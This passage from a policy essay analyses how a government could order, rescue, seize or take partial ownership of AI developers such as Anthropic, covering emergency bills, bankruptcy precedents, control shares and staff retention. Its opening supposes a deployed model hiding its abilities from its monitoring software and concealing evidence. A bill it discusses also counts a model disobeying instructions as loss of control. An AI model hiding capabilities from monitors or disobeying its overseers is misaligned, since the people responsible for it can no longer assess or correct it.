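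Suppose a model already in use hides some of its abilities from the software that monitors it, but nobody has been hurt. The House bill would let the secretary act at once. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first that a disaster was close, which could be very difficult if the model was hiding the evidence.

The House bill would also make it hard for a company to resist an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. That speed makes sense in a real emergency, but would also suit an official who wanted to punish a company. The bill's definition of losing control is broad enough to include a model that disobeys an instruction in any "high-stakes context".

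Fines of up to $20 million a day might not be enough to make a very large company obey an order. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The attorney general could also go to court, which would probably matter more. The bill is less clear about models a company uses only internally, because it defines the companies it covers as those that sell access to their technology.

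Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft AI safety bill and that the company promised to revise it. Anthropic had called its proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model.

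Justice Jackson's categories support Hashim, even though the government has no clear power to stop one now. Congress is currently silent, and if it instead required officials to prove their case to a judge, they would find it harder to justify informal restrictions like the one on Fable 5. Anthropic could reply that this is a reason to support the draft, because a company should know what it has done wrong and have a chance to answer before it loses its business.

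### Financial collapse

Anthropic does not seem close to failing. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But the company has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing, about six times its cash. It could not meet those commitments for long if its revenue fell sharply.

If an AI developer failed, the government could let it go bankrupt and bid for its assets, or lend it money under Title III of the Defense Production Act. Either would require money that Congress had already appropriated for a suitable purpose. The Federal Reserve can no longer rescue a single company, and the federal power to wind down large failing firms covers only financial companies. A rescue on the scale of Anthropic's commitments would almost certainly need a new law and an appropriation.

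General Motors is the best precedent. In a similar bankruptcy sale, a new government-backed company could buy the model weights and the customer contracts, take over the leases it wanted and leave the rest with the old company. The cloud companies and landlords would bear much of the loss. They would have more bargaining power than most of GM's creditors had, because the new company could not run its models without their computers.

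The government might have to act even faster than it did with GM. GM's factories stayed where they were during the bankruptcy sale, but an AI developer's researchers could leave, especially if the shares that made up much of their pay had become worthless. The old shareholders would probably receive little or nothing, since judges in the Northern Rock and AIG cases asked what the shares would have been worth without public help.

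### Taking only the control shares

Taking over a healthy AI developer could cost far more, unless the government took only the shares needed for control. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) considers a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and still choose the board.

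At many technology companies, control isn't proportional to ownership, which could further reduce the price of a takeover. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock but controls 61 percent of the votes. A nonprofit holds 26 percent of OpenAI but can appoint OpenAI's whole board.

Anthropic goes further. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes two special kinds of stock:

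- **Class T** lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board.
- **Class F** gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The company planned to issue this stock just before the public sale.

Each class consists of one share, and neither share gives its holder any claim on the company's profits or assets. Investors can buy Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

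A government could therefore control Anthropic by acquiring only its Class T and Class F shares, while buying every Class A share would not give it control. Porcaro expects the Class T and Class F shares to cost something, since control of Anthropic is valuable, but thinks their price could be far below the company's target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

The government would need both shares. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. If that rule still applied after a seizure, the founders might be able to eliminate the share by leaving. A law authorizing the seizure would have to deal with this.

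### Would a court accept the low price?

The government would argue that it owes the market value of two shares that will never pay a dividend. The trust would not lose any money by giving up its share. In the Kimball Laundry case, the Supreme Court excluded any special value the property had to the Army, so the government could also argue that its own need for Anthropic should not raise the price.

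But market value is what a willing buyer would pay, and someone would surely pay a great deal for control of Anthropic. The founders would ask for that amount. Since nobody has ever sold these shares, a court might find their market value too hard to determine and use another standard, as *Pung* allows.

The larger claim would come from the other shareholders, who would keep their stock but might see its price fall. If the takeover reduced the company's value by 10 percent, they would lose about $140 billion. Porcaro thinks their case could be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' profits against the public benefit named in its charter. It has also warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

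These warnings concern the trust, not the government. Anthropic's shareholders could point out that in 2014 the Federal Circuit similarly distinguished the risks that car dealers had accepted from a demand by the government. They could also cite the Pewee coal case, in which the court found a taking even though the owners kept title.

Germany has tried something close to Porcaro's idea with Rosneft's subsidiaries, and did not have to pay compensation. But the order the German court upheld was for six months, and Rosneft was a state-controlled company from a hostile country.

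An American court might accept a low price for the two shares, particularly the one held in trust. It is much less likely to accept that price as full compensation if officials then used their control to move Anthropic's computers to military work and drive away its customers. If they ran the company much as before, the other shareholders could claim less, but the government would also gain less from the takeover.

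### Would the staff stay?

jhallard argues that a government could win control of an AI developer and ruin it in the process. In the essay's invented example, a company obeys an order to retrain its model but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, probably people who work on safety and can afford to give up their shares. Their departure disrupts other projects. Investors grow nervous, the company struggles to pay for the computers it has ordered, and the government rescues it in return for seats on the board. By then customers and more of the staff have gone to competitors.

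Earlier seizures partly answer the question, because coal mines and steel mills kept producing under their old managers. A government that wanted to change one decision at an AI developer could also keep the existing managers and leave everything else alone.

But coal miners did much the same work before and after a seizure, and their output was easy to measure. It is harder to tell when a researcher has stopped trying hard. Researchers could also leave, since many leading ones are already rich and California does not let companies stop them from joining a competitor. In 1946 a judge could fine the miners' union for a strike but could not have forced a miner who quit to return.

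The example of the mines is therefore good evidence that a government could keep an existing model running, which might be enough in a short war, but weak evidence that the company would go on producing better ones. Researchers would have fewer places to go if the government took over every American developer at once, though they could still retire or move abroad. The Cairo Review notes that a Chinese lab could also fall behind after nationalization if its best researchers left, even if the state gave it plenty of computing power.

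The conflict with the Pentagon did not scare investors away from Anthropic, which was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion nine months later. This counts a little against jhallard's prediction about money, but the Pentagon only excluded the company, and investors might react differently if it forced Anthropic to change its model.

jhallard also points out that staff may lose their power as AI automates research. A lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers can break under pressure, whereas one that depends on 15 executives would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. Automation is central to Anthropic's own plans. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as using AI to improve AI. If the plan succeeds, a government that waits may find the company much easier to control.

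### Proposals for public ownership

Some supporters of a takeover would accept losing staff. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want the government to step in if the companies fail financially. Research would move to public institutions like the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the computers like water or electricity utilities. Employees would receive civil-service pay, and those who wanted more could leave.

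Schneier and Sanders expect financial trouble because models are expensive, lose their lead within months and compete with free ones. Their pay policy would be a serious problem if only one developer failed, but less damaging in a general collapse, when few private companies could offer researchers more. They wrote in August 2026, before Anthropic's filing showed how much cash it had, and the collapse they were preparing for looks less likely to come soon now.

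Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take AI from its owners without paying them or waiting for a collapse. Ackerman sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich people. The act does not allow this, because its power to requisition property has lapsed. Congress could restore that power, but the Constitution would still require just compensation.

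Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies through a levy paid in shares. Half of Anthropic would be worth $700 billion at its target valuation, and the government would have to pay that unless the courts accepted the levy as a tax rather than a taking. The levy might also bring less control than supporters expect, because half of Anthropic's Class A shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes. The public would mainly gain a share of the profits.

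President Trump has also discussed federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was not taking part.

Adam Thierer opposes all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that companies find out what works by competing, and that a government with a stake in some of them would end up choosing which firms and products succeed. He would rather address AI's risks with broad taxes and general regulations. The Senate's worries about the Pentagon's shareholdings give his argument some support. The argument applies less well to a short wartime seizure, when the government may care more about using existing models than about which company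 builds the next one.

The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will avoid owning AI developers outright for as long as it can. In this view, "soft nationalization" has already begun. The government first asks for information and early access to models, then sets conditions on their release, and later brings the companies into classified military work. A formal takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred, such as the arrival of a model with alarming new abilities or a sudden Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" as a possible response to artificial superintelligence.

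This prediction fits American policy since 2025 better than the prediction of a sudden takeover does. Officials have bought shares, excluded a supplier and reviewed models, but they have not tried to run an AI developer. But the term is so broad that almost any new regulation could count as evidence for the prediction. A company that must show officials its model before release has lost some freedom, but its owners still choose its managers and keep its profits.
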